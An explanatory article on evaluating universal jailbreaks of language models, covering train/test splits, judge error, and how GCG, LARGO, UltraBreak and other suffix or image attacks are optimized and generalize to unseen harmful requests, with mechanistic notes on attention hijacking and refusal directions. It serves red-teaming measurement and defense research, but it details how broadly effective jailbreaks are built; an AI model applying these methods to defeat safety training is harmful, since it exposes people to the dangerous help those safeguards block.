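# Testing whether a jailbreak works on harmful requests it never saw

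## What does it mean to test a jailbreak on requests it never saw?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Companies that release chat models put them through safety training, which teaches them to decline requests for help with, say, a nerve agent or malware, while still answering ordinary questions. Many companies also run filters that screen the user's text and the model's reply. A person using a jailbreak changes only the input text and leaves the model and filters as they are.

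Some jailbreaks work on only one request, while others get harmful answers again when the attacker attaches the same text to a new request. A reusable attack like this is usually called a universal jailbreak. It is more worrying because one person can find the attack and anyone else can then copy it, as Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*.

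Nobody can test a jailbreak on every harmful request, so researchers borrow a procedure from machine learning. They build the jailbreak using some requests and test it on others they didn't use.

A *behavior* is one harmful request used as a test item, and a *behavior set* is a collection of them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 behaviors. A *suffix* is a string that the attacker adds after the request, usually gibberish found by an automatic search. A *prompt template* is a fixed text, usually written by a person, with a slot for any request. The *judge* is the person, model or rule that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak, and the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of behaviors for which the judge counts the response as a success.

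Behaviors also differ by how the attacker used them. *Training behaviors* are those the search optimized on or a human author looked at while writing the jailbreak. *Held-out behaviors* had no influence on the attack. They can easily lose that status by accident. If a researcher tries ten finished suffixes on a fresh list of behaviors and keeps the best one, the list has influenced the attack, and its items are now *validation behaviors*.

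### Breadth, and how a test estimates it

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an ASR to the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors care about the patients in the trial mostly because those patients are evidence about others. An ASR likewise matters as an estimate of how an attack would do over some wider population of harmful requests. For one fixed attack *a*, this idea leads to a definition of breadth. Let D be the population, and let s(a, r) be 1 if the attack really obtains a harmful answer to request r, and 0 if it does not. Then:

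breadth(a) = E[ s(a, r) ], for a random request r from D

That is the chance that the attack works on a random request from the population. Nobody can compute it, so a test takes n held-out behaviors and a judge J, and reports:

held-out ASR = (1/n) × [ J(a, r₁) + … + J(a, rₙ) ]

Three things can come between the ASR and the breadth, apart from the luck of the draw.

One is the population, D, which should contain requests that a model ought to refuse. Published lists do not always meet this standard, so an attack can score well on them without overcoming a model's safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had based on companies' usage policies. With no attack, models gave "harmful" answers to between 31% and 52% of them. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven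 were borderline and two were harmless.

The judge also affects the ASR. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges against human labels and notes that one judge may accept a response that another rejects. If a judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures, the expected ASR is TPR × breadth + FPR × (1 − breadth). These rates can vary with the subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues checked their automatic judge against 600 human labels. It missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so an attack of equal breadth in both fields would look weaker in biology. If the training behaviors lean towards one field and the held-out ones towards another, part of any difference between the two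 scores may come from the judge.

The result also depends on the number of tries, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports judge scores for ten answers to each prompt. Most prompts got the same score every time, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. Counting a behavior as broken if any of many answers is harmful therefore measures something different from judging a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, with a very random setting and 50 tries each, the "attack" succeeded on 83% of them.

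Suppose a search produces a suffix that succeeds on 24 of its 25 training behaviors and on 40 of 100 new ones. The generalization gap is training ASR minus held-out ASR, which here is 96% minus 40%, or 56 percentage points.

The score of 24 out of 25 shows that the search worked, but it is poor evidence of breadth because the search kept this suffix for scoring well on those 25 requests. Selection alone can inflate a score. If we test a thousand independent attacks, each with a true breadth of exactly 40%, on 25 requests and keep the best, the winner will more often than not score 18 or higher (72%), although it is no better than the rest. A real search inflates the score further because it also edits its candidates to do better on those particular requests.

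None of that used the 100 new behaviors, so 40% is a fair estimate of the suffix's breadth over the population they came from, give or take the uncertainty of a sample of 100. The estimate may still need correcting for the judge's errors. If the pooled error rates of the FAR.AI judge carried over (it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks), a measured 40% would correspond to a true breadth of about 51%. The figure is also an average. The suffix might work on every request about fraud and on none about weapons, in which case a list with more fraud requests would have given a higher number.

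### Every request, most requests, or all ten on a list

Some descriptions of universal jailbreaks, read literally, claim success on every request in D, not just on average. Zou and colleagues aim for a suffix that makes the model go along with any instruction the user chooses. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes a suffix that an attacker can add to any harmful question the model would normally refuse, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the image of a master key. Testing a finite list of requests can't prove such a claim, but a single failure refutes it. Even on Vicuna-7B, an open model with light safety training, the best suffix that Zou and colleagues tested failed on 2 of 100 new behaviors.

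In practice, researchers often require only an average success rate above a threshold. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 random combinations of known tricks against current models and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Under this rule, a universal jailbreak can fail on nearly a quarter of the requests in its best field and on every request in the other four, and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one field. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) instead treats universality as a matter of degree, with no cutoff, and measures it on instructions separate from the ten used in the suffix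 search.

A contest or bug bounty might instead offer a prize for one attack that gets good answers to every question on a short list, say ten. If the contestants can read the questions while they work, all ten are training behaviors, and a perfect score is much the same kind of result as the 24 of 25 above.

A held-out split directly measures only a jailbreak's average success rate. It can disprove the claim that the jailbreak works on every request, but it can't prove it. It also can't test whether the jailbreak works on a particular list of questions unless the organizers withhold some of them.

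### New requests and new models

The practice of testing on unseen inputs came from research on image classifiers, as did the term "universal". In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one faint pattern of pixels that would change a classifier's label for almost any photograph. They called a pattern universal if it changed the label of at least a share 1 − δ of natural images, where the researcher picks δ. Their algorithm goes through a set of images, adjusts the pattern whenever an image still gets its old label, and stops once the share of changed labels in that set passes the target. This guarantees a high score on that set whenever the algorithm stops, so they built each pattern on 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. The pattern for a network called CaffeNet changed the label of 93.1% of the images used to build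 it and 93.3% of the new ones. Across six networks and two ways of limiting the pattern's strength, the rate on new images was never more than 2.4 points lower than the rate on the training images.

Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to text. They searched for triggers, a few words that would push a model to a chosen prediction on any input, by minimizing the expected loss over inputs from a dataset. The expected loss has the same form as the definition of breadth, with loss in place of success. For each task they generated the triggers on the development set, a portion of the data normally reserved for tuning, and scored them on the test set. The test set of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was not public, so they built those triggers on 2,000 examples held out of the training data and scored them on the development set. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows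 from another, adding a single word could cut accuracy on one class of examples from about 90% to below 1%.

Both teams also tested whether their attacks worked on models other than the one they were built on (*model transfer*). This is separate from whether an attack works on new inputs, and the results can differ sharply. The pattern built on CaffeNet fooled that network on 93.3% of new images, but it fooled another network, VGG-16, on 39.9%. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), "universal" referred to transfer across images, not models. People writing about jailbreaks now use it for either.

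Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models, some of which also worked on commercial models such as GPT-3.5. This encouraged a belief that such attacks transfer to models in general. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this belief on 13 open models. They used the same search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens in the suffix to make a compliant opening more likely. They optimized on a random 25 of 50 AdvBench behaviors and measured ΔASR, the attack success rate (ASR) with the suffix minus the ASR without it, with negative values set to zero. The subtraction matters because one of the models, Koala-7B, gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests without any suffix.

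In the main experiment, they optimized suffixes on one group of models and tested them on others, using *the same 25 behaviors* for both. The suffixes transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the mean ΔASR was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β, whose developers had used human or AI preference judgments in safety training. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

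In a later experiment they kept the model fixed and changed the requests, and the attacks did carry over. On four models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good examples, suffixes did slightly better on 25 unseen AdvBench behaviors than on the 25 they were optimized on. They also worked on four other benchmarks, including one about hate speech, a subject absent from the optimization, though noticeably less well on one of the four. The "not universal" in the title therefore refers to models, not requests.

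| | Same model as in the search | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| **Training behaviors** | Did the search work? In Meade and colleagues, well on the imitation-trained models, but a mean ΔASR of only 4 points on Llama2-13B-Chat | Model transfer alone. Inconsistent; mean ΔASR of zero on three models |
| **Held-out behaviors** | Breadth. On four imitation-trained models, higher than on the training behaviors | Both at once. In Zou and colleagues, one suffix scored 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 1.8% on Claude 2, over 388 new behaviors |

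The study's limits affect how far to trust the results in the lower left, which favor attackers. Meade and colleagues note that the requests in their benchmarks are all of similar length, and that they scored only whether an answer was harmful, not whether it addressed the request. They tried only one attack method, on models that are now several generations old.

The lower right cell is the closest to what an outside attacker faces, and the hardest to interpret. A score of 1.8% there could mean that the suffix was narrow, or just that Claude 2 was a different target from the model used in the search. Separating the two explanations requires testing the suffix on new behaviors with the model used in the search.

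## How is one attack optimized on several behaviors and then tested on others?

Zou and colleagues ran that test in 2023 on two open models, and later work on shared suffixes has mostly kept their design. An attacker who has an open model can compute the probability of any text it might write, and an automatic search can use those probabilities. The search changes only the suffix and leaves the requests as they are, because the goal is a suffix that also works on requests it wasn't optimized on.

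### One loss for many requests

The search needs a number that improves gradually. Success itself doesn't, because nearly every early suffix gets a refusal and one refusal looks much like another. Zou and colleagues therefore score the opening of the reply. For each training behavior r they write a target opening t, which agrees to the request and restates it. The loss of a suffix p on that behavior is:

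L(p, r) = −log P( t | r + p )

Here P( t | r + p ) is the probability that the model begins its reply with t when given the request r followed by the suffix p. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with t, and it grows as t becomes less likely.

The optimization target is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, because this pattern can be used for every request. A full answer would fit only one request, and each request has many acceptable answers. Agreement alone would be too weak a target, because a suffix could produce it by making the model drop the request and do something else. Restating the request keeps the reply on the subject. This method assumes that a model that starts to comply will usually continue. It doesn't always, so the researchers judge the replies separately instead of counting a low loss as success.

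With m training behaviors and one shared suffix, the search looks for:

the p that minimizes L(p, r₁) + L(p, r₂) + … + L(p, rₘ)

Each behavior has its own target opening, but p is the same in every term. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so a complete failure on one behavior raises the loss sharply. Take three training behaviors. Suffix A gets the target opening with probability 95% on two of them and 0.1% on the third, for a total loss of 7.01. Suffix B gets it with probability 60% on all three, for a total of 1.53. B has a much lower loss, although A does much better on two of the three behaviors. B is also the suffix that gets all three target openings if the model always picks its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), because each token in an opening with a probability of 60% must have at least a 60% chance of coming next.

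Dividing the sum by m gives the average loss over the training behaviors and doesn't change which suffix is best. That average estimates, from m examples, the expected loss that Wallace and colleagues defined for their triggers. With a single training behavior, the search can settle on text that helps only with that request, but with 25, such text lowers one term and may well raise others. The sum is meant to favor text that helps with harmful requests in general, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, since the 25 requests can share a feature that other harmful requests lack.

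The search begins with one behavior and adds the next only when the suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this works better than optimizing on all the behaviors from the start. If a search over 25 behaviors runs out of steps while stuck on the fifteenth, the last ten have no influence on the suffix but still count towards the training ASR. The training ASR is then partly a held-out score, so the generalization gap looks smaller than it should.

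### Twenty-five behaviors and a hundred others

Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimize one 20-token suffix on 25 AdvBench behaviors for 500 steps, then tested it on those 25 and on 100 others from the same set. They did this separately for Vicuna-7B and for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had much stronger safety training. They also ran three older search methods, GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt. GBDA and PEZ treat the tokens as continuous during the search. AutoPrompt is closer to GCG, but at each step it considers replacements at only one position in the suffix, chosen in advance, while GCG considers replacements at every position.

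| Search method | Vicuna-7B, 25 training behaviors | Vicuna-7B, 100 held-out behaviors | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 25 training behaviors | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 held-out behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 4% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 96% | 98% | 36% | 35% |
| GCG | 100% | 98% | 88% | 84% |

These results are for 2023 models and are now historical, but they are a good example of how to read a train and test split.

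On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 22 of 25 training behaviors and 84 of 100 held-out ones, a gap of four percentage points. One more failure among the training behaviors would have closed the gap, so 25 behaviors are too few to distinguish it from no gap. On Vicuna, two of the methods did better on the held-out behaviors than on the training ones, presumably by luck.

AutoPrompt has an even smaller gap on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one point, but its suffix fails on about two thirds of requests. GBDA has no gap there because it never works. The gap is the difference between two scores, so it can be small even when both are low. AutoPrompt underfits, meaning it can't find a suffix that does well even on the 25 requests it is optimized on, so its score has little room to fall on new ones. The suffix in the earlier example overfits, working on 24 of 25 training behaviors but only 40% of new ones. Attacks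 should be compared for breadth by their held-out ASR, with the gap used only to find out why that score is low.

In their overview of results, Zou and colleagues give 100% and 88% for GCG and 96% and 36% for the best earlier method. These are training scores, so readers who quote them are reporting success on the behaviors used to optimize the attack, rather than on unseen ones. The difference between training and test scores is small here.

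### A shared suffix against one suffix per request

The same experiment contains a stranger result. When Zou and colleagues ran a separate GCG search for each of the first 100 AdvBench behaviors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, only 56% of the searches succeeded. The shared suffix worked on 84% of behaviors that it had never met. (AutoPrompt went the other way, with 45% for separate suffixes and 35% for the shared one.)

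A perfect search on a single request would find a suffix that works at least as well on that request as the shared suffix, because the shared suffix is one of its candidates. The 56% therefore reflects how often a 500-step search gets stuck. The shared search may get stuck less often because each new behavior changes the loss, which can move the suffix out of a dead end. It also spends more computation on its one suffix because it checks each candidate against up to 25 requests.

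The gap between the two scores could also have less interesting explanations. The scores come from different lists of 100 behaviors. The 84% also rests on one suffix, while the 56% summarizes 100 searches, so a lucky run would have a large effect on the 84%.

Later results make luck, or something particular to the setup, look more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, ran both versions of GCG on 19 open models, and separate suffixes scored higher than shared ones on 18 of them. On Llama 2 7B Chat, separate suffixes scored 31.9% and shared ones 21.1% over the text behaviors in the test set. The paper doesn't name the requests used to optimize the shared suffixes, so even the 21.1% may include some training behaviors. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025), a paper on a rival search method, used GCG as a baseline on the same model and got 39%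 with separate suffixes and 9.5% with a shared one.

Published scores for a shared GCG suffix on the same model include 84%, 21.1% and 9.5%. The studies differ in many ways. Li and colleagues optimized 200-token suffixes on 10 requests, while Zou and colleagues optimized 20-token suffixes on 25. The HarmBench test includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which almost always fail because the judge counts only the actual text as a success. Even without those requests, the score is far below 84%. The shared suffix scored 20% on HarmBench's 200 plain requests, which its designers modeled on AdvBench and similar sets.

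The judges probably account for part of it. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt at the request as a success and allowed for human judgment. Mazeika and colleagues describe the AdvBench metric as a search for particular strings in the reply, and found that it agreed with human labels on only about 70% of replies, compared with 93% for their own classifier. The string-matching score can also change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the researcher lets the model write. The 84% could still be correct, but a held-out ASR describes one suffix from one search under one judge, so crediting it to GCG as a method takes more than one run.

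### Best suffix, any suffix

In the same paper as the test on 100 held-out behaviors, Zou and colleagues ran a separate test of suffixes on models that had played no part in the search. They ran two searches with different random seeds on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third that added two Guanaco models, using 25 training behaviors each time. They then tested the resulting suffixes on 388 other behaviors, so both the requests and the models were new.

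| What counts as success on the 388 behaviors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer with no attack | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| At least one of the four strings works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

The score of the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix is an ordinary held-out ASR, measured with one fixed string on a new model. It estimates the suffix's breadth on that model, as defined earlier.

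Reporting the better of two suffixes turns the 388 behaviors into validation behaviors, because the choice depends on how each suffix scores on them. The resulting bias is small in this case. If the two suffixes were equally good, with a true breadth of about 34%, picking the higher score would add less than 1.5 points on average. The bigger change is that the score now describes what an attacker gets by trying both suffixes on GPT-4 and keeping the better one, rather than what a typical search produces. The better suffix could be different for each target model.

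Counting a behavior as broken when any of the strings works is a different kind of claim. With k suffixes the score is:

any-suffix ASR = (1/n) × Σ max[ J(p₁, rᵢ), …, J(pₖ, rᵢ) ]

No single string needs to work on nearly that many requests. Four strings that each work on 30% of requests could give an any-suffix score of 30% if they all work on the same ones, or 100% if together they cover every request. The score is relevant to an attacker willing to make four attempts per request, but it measures the breadth of the four strings as a group.

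If the three strings that succeeded on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of behaviors on GPT-4 had worked independently of one another, at least one of them would have worked on about 65% of behaviors. Even with a fourth string added, the actual figure was 46.9%. The strings must have tended to succeed on the same requests, which suggests that some requests were easy for all of them and others hard for all of them.

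Google's PaLM-2 gave replies that varied from one try to the next, so Zou and colleagues drew eight and counted a success if any was harmful. One fixed suffix reached 36.1% this way, and the any-suffix score was 66.0%. If they drew eight replies for every string, the 66.0% allows up to 32 replies per behavior. It isn't comparable with the GPT-4 figures, where each string got a single reply.

The paper also reports transfer rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. These are close to the any-suffix scores and well above what any single suffix achieved on GPT-4. A reader could easily mistake them for a measure of how broadly one universal suffix works.

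They also describe an experiment in which one of them reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them through. This suggests that the model's remaining protection was weak. It isn't evidence of how broadly the suffix works, because the person changed the requests, the one part of the input that a universal attack has to leave alone, and did so after seeing which ones had failed.

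### Who decides when the search stops

A search like GCG produces a new suffix at every step, so researchers have to choose one. For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues took the suffix with the lowest training loss from each 500-step run, without using the held-out behaviors to choose it.

It may not pick the best suffix, however. They found that the success rate on models outside the search rose during the first half of the run and then fell, while the training loss flattened out. They read this as a sign of overfitting to the models in the search. Stopping earlier would have given a better attack, and researchers can choose when to stop by tracking the score on new behaviors or new models during the search. This is called early stopping. It is common in machine learning, and it is sound if the behaviors they track are separate from the ones used for the final score.

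In LARGO, Li and colleagues search over the numbers that represent text inside the model, then have the model turn the result into ordinary sentences, so that the suffix reads like an innocuous paragraph. To make a shared suffix, they average the loss over batches of 10 requests. For early stopping, they compute the current suffix's attack success rate (ASR) after each epoch (a pass through the training requests), using test queries that are not in the training set.

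Up to this point the test queries are held out, but the algorithm then uses the ASR on them to choose a suffix. If a suffix's test ASR exceeds a threshold, the search stops and returns that suffix. If none does before the epochs run out, the search returns the suffix with the highest test ASR. The test queries are therefore validation behaviors by the definition in the first section, even though they never enter the loss.

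This affects the published result if the final score uses the same queries as the stopping rule. Li and colleagues report that a suffix optimized on 10 prompts succeeded on 20% to 22% of 200 test prompts, depending on the model. They describe a training set and a test set but no third set. The natural reading is that the stopping rule used the 200 test prompts, though they don't say so outright. If so, the reported figure is a validation score.

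Choosing the best suffix by its test score could inflate that score by a few points. Refinement runs for at most 15 rounds. Suppose it produced 15 suffixes that each truly work on 17.5% of requests, and each was tested on 200 prompts. Chance alone would typically move each score two or three points in either direction, and the highest of the 15 would average about 22%, which is the score reported for Llama 2 7B. The real inflation is probably smaller, because successive suffixes resemble one another, all are tested on the same 200 prompts, and some are better than others. Using a threshold has a similar effect, because a suffix is more likely to cross it when chance raises its score.

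An error of four or five points would not erase LARGO's lead over GCG, which scored between 5.5% and 9.5% in the same setting. The shared suffix's 22% is less certain than that lead, because of both the stopping rule and the judge, which counts a reply as a success if it has no refusal phrase and contains keywords from the request. Under StrongREJECT, a stricter grader based on GPT-4, LARGO's score with separate suffixes on Llama 2 7B dropped from 42% to 28%. If the shared suffix lost the same proportion, its score would be about 15%.

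Li and colleagues could easily have fixed this by choosing the suffix on 100 of the 200 prompts and scoring it once on the other 100.

### Separate behaviors for tuning and for scoring

HarmBench has such a division built in. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 behaviors and split them into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, with roughly the same mix of categories in both. Developers of attacks and defenses may tune on the validation behaviors as much as they like, but not on the test behaviors or on others that mean the same thing. That last condition matters for older results because AdvBench, by the same researchers' count, contains only 58 distinct behaviors, so 25 training and 100 held-out items from it can't all be different.

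Mazeika and colleagues also supply separate classifiers, built on different base models, for use during the search (the validation classifier) and for the final score (the test classifier). A search that checks its successes with the same classifier that later scores it can learn to exploit that classifier's mistakes, and they found several earlier attacks built this way. The validation classifier agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, and the test classifier 93.2%. They consider the two distinct enough for this purpose, which may be optimistic. The validation classifier also made 26 of the test classifier's 41 mistakes, so a suffix that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the other.

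HarmBench's split, however, tests whether an automatic attack method works without a person adjusting it to each case. The method's settings are chosen without using the test behaviors, but in the standard procedure the method then receives those behaviors and builds new prompts for each one. For instance, the rules allow separate GCG suffixes to be optimized directly on the test behaviors. A method can therefore score high on the test set even if none of its suffixes work on any other request.

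To measure how broadly one shared attack works on HarmBench, a researcher would have to keep the test behaviors out of the search. The search could use some of the validation set's 80 text behaviors to compute the loss and the rest to choose when to stop. The researcher could then score the chosen suffix once on the test set's 320 text behaviors.

### An image in place of a suffix

The same design works for models that read pictures as well as text. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) present UltraBreak, a single image that an attacker submits alongside any harmful request. Ideally, the image would maximize the number of successes over all harmful requests and all target models. The attacker doesn't have all of these, so the search minimizes the summed loss over a few requests on one open model, the surrogate. To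 reduce overfitting, they randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image during the search, and they use a loss that is low for replies close in meaning to the target opening.

The attack was trained on five requests from each of the ten topics in SafeBench, a set of 500 requests. The SafeBench test set excluded those 50 requests and three whole topics (legal, financial and health advice) where a model might reasonably answer, which left 315. The attack was also tested on AdvBench and the 1,680 requests of MM-SafetyBench, neither of which was used in training. The surrogate model was Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, and the judge was the HarmBench classifier.

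| Test set | Surrogate, no attack | Surrogate, with UltraBreak | Five other open models, no attack | Five other open models, with UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, 315 held-out requests | 18.4% | 81.6% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 72.7% | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 26.2% | 57.3% | 35.1% | 58.5% |

The surrogate's scores measure only breadth, and they are high on all three sets. The main results include no score on the training requests, so the generalization gap can't be computed from them. On the other five models, SafeBench gives the highest ASR, but those models already answered 41% of its requests without an attack. The attack raises ASR over the baseline by 30 points on SafeBench, 46 on AdvBench and 23 on MM-SafetyBench.

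Part of the gain comes from a fixed instruction that UltraBreak adds to the text of each request. Cui and colleagues tested that text without the image. On four of the other models it scored 40.8% on SafeBench, against 71.8% for the whole attack. On one of them, LLaVA, the text alone did slightly better than the whole attack. The held-out test therefore measures the breadth of the image and the text together.

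Cui and colleagues also used SafeBench partly as a validation set. They compared four settings for the image-smoothing term in the loss by their SafeBench scores on two of the target models. The scores for the setting they kept are identical to those in the main results, so the comparison evidently used the same 315 requests. They chose a setting that they expected to vary less between models over the one with the highest average, so the bias in the SafeBench results is probably slight. The AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench results are less exposed to this bias.

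Results for UMK, a rival attack that optimizes an image and a text suffix together, show why success on the surrogate should be reported separately. On the held-out SafeBench requests, UMK succeeded 97.8% of the time on the surrogate, beating UltraBreak. On the other five models it averaged 20%, about half the success rate with no attack. A test that used new requests but no new models would have ranked UMK first.

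UltraBreak also transfers poorly to larger models. On a subset of SafeBench and AdvBench, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests with no attack and 26% with the image. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the image lowered the rate from 30% to 20%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to size, since both 2025 models are far larger than the surrogate. Poor generalization to new requests can't be the explanation, because the image worked on 82% of new SafeBench requests on the surrogate.

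## Why does an attack built on a single behavior often work on others?

Most suffixes optimized on a single request also work on at least a few others, and some work on hundreds, even though the search doesn't reward working on other requests. Researchers have studied the models' internals to find out why, and their explanations lead to different predictions about new requests.

### How far 1,200 suffixes carried

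Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) report the largest measurement for a single model in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimizing each suffix on one AdvBench behavior. They then attached every suffix to each of 741 harmful instructions from AdvBench and StrongREJECT (which includes a list of requests as well as the grader mentioned earlier), for a total of 889,200 prompts. A suffix's universality score is the share of the 741 instructions on which it works.

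Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

These scores aren't strictly held-out, because the 741 instructions include the one that the search used. The correction is tiny. If a suffix has a score S and works on its own training behavior, then:

held-out ASR = (741 × S − 1) / 740

This is lower than S by (1 − S)/740, which is at most 0.14 percentage points. A score of 2% drops by 0.13 points and a score of 60% by 0.05. A few suffixes just above the 2% line would fall below it, but the overall pattern would stay the same.

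The 2% threshold is low, however. A suffix that passes it works on at least 15 of the 741 instructions, so at least 14 besides the one it was trained on. Some of those may be the training request in other words. The HarmBench team counted 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench, which is about nine versions of each on average. A suffix that worked only on versions of its training request would therefore score about 1%, or more if AdvBench has many versions of that request. Rewordings can't explain a score of 20%, which means the suffix works on nearly 150 instructions.

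Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran smaller checks on two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1. But most of the evidence on how attacks spread across behaviors comes from one model with about two billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies now sell.

### One suffix is a sample of one

All 1,200 suffixes came from the same method on the same model, yet some barely worked outside their own request and others worked on more than half the list. So if a researcher runs one search and reports its score, that score could fall almost anywhere in this range.

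Testing that suffix on more requests doesn't help much in estimating the search method's average breadth. Suppose a method's suffixes have an average breadth of 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Testing one of them on 740 requests measures that suffix's breadth to within about 1.5 points (one standard error), but as an estimate of the method's average, the result is typically off by 15 points. Running ten searches and testing each suffix on a different 74 requests uses the same number of prompts and reduces the typical error to about 5 points.

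Picking the best of the 1,200 suffixes adds little bias here. With 741 instructions, chance moves a score by less than 2 points, so a suffix that scores 60% probably works on close to 60% of such requests. An attacker who runs only one search should expect a much lower success rate.

Differences like these may also help explain why published scores for shared GCG suffixes on Llama 2 7B Chat differ so widely. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues' searches each used one request, and searches over several might give more uniform results.

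### From the suffix to the first word of the reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues also looked for the difference between broad and narrow suffixes. Their explanation depends on the order of the text a chat model processes. The request comes first, then the attack suffix, then a few fixed template tokens, which the software around the model adds to mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The model computes the first token of its reply from its internal state at the last template token, so information about the request, including any sign that it is harmful, has to reach that position to affect how the reply opens.

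Attention carries the information there. In each layer of the model, a token takes in a weighted sum of vectors from itself and the tokens before it, and the model computes the weights as it goes. At the last template token, the sum has three sources:

attention output = part from the request + part from the suffix + part from the template

Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention between the suffix and the last template tokens. The suffix was still in the prompt, but those tokens could no longer receive information from it directly, and the attack failed. The suffix therefore works mainly through this direct connection.

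A suffix's dominance score measures how much of the output comes from the suffix. A high score means that the suffix has displaced the request's influence at the position where the reply begins. GCG suffixes had unusually high scores, and the suffixes that worked on more instructions tended to score higher.

A suffix may work on many requests because the suffix and the template are the same in every prompt, and only the request changes. A suffix that works by overriding the request should do so for most requests, while one that works by fitting the wording of its training request should fail elsewhere. Either kind can lower the loss on one request equally well, so which kind a search finds may be largely a matter of luck. That would explain the wide spread in how well suffixes transfer, although the experiments don't test this last step.

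The suffix can't crowd out the request completely, or the model would have nothing to answer. The target opening in GCG restates the request, so the model must still use some of the request's content to produce it. Later tokens of the reply can also attend to the request directly, so a suffix may need to control only the opening.

In the blocking experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed one connection and the attack failed, which is causal evidence that suffixes need this route to succeed. Broad and narrow suffixes may both need it, though, so the experiment doesn't explain why some suffixes are broader than others. The link between dominance and breadth is a correlation across suffixes, and some third property, such as the kind of tokens a suffix contains, could raise both.

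A mitigation experiment gives further evidence that hijacking helps cause attacks to succeed. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the hijacking inside the model, the attack success rate fell by at least half, with little loss in performance on ordinary tasks. If hijacking were only a side effect of a successful suffix, weakening it shouldn't have lowered the success rate. Up to half of the successes remained, so either the mitigation was incomplete or some suffixes work another way. As a defense, the mitigation would need a separate test against suffixes that an attacker optimizes on the protected model.

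*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports similar results. An attention sink is a token that draws far more attention from later tokens than its content justifies, as punctuation and template tokens often do. Tokens in jailbreak suffixes tend to become sinks, and weakening their influence cut attack success by up to 84%. The paper traces the effect to a pattern in the model's activations that earlier research had linked to refusal.

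### Refusal as one direction

The link to refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in that space:

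refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

They did this for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the direction that best controlled refusal.

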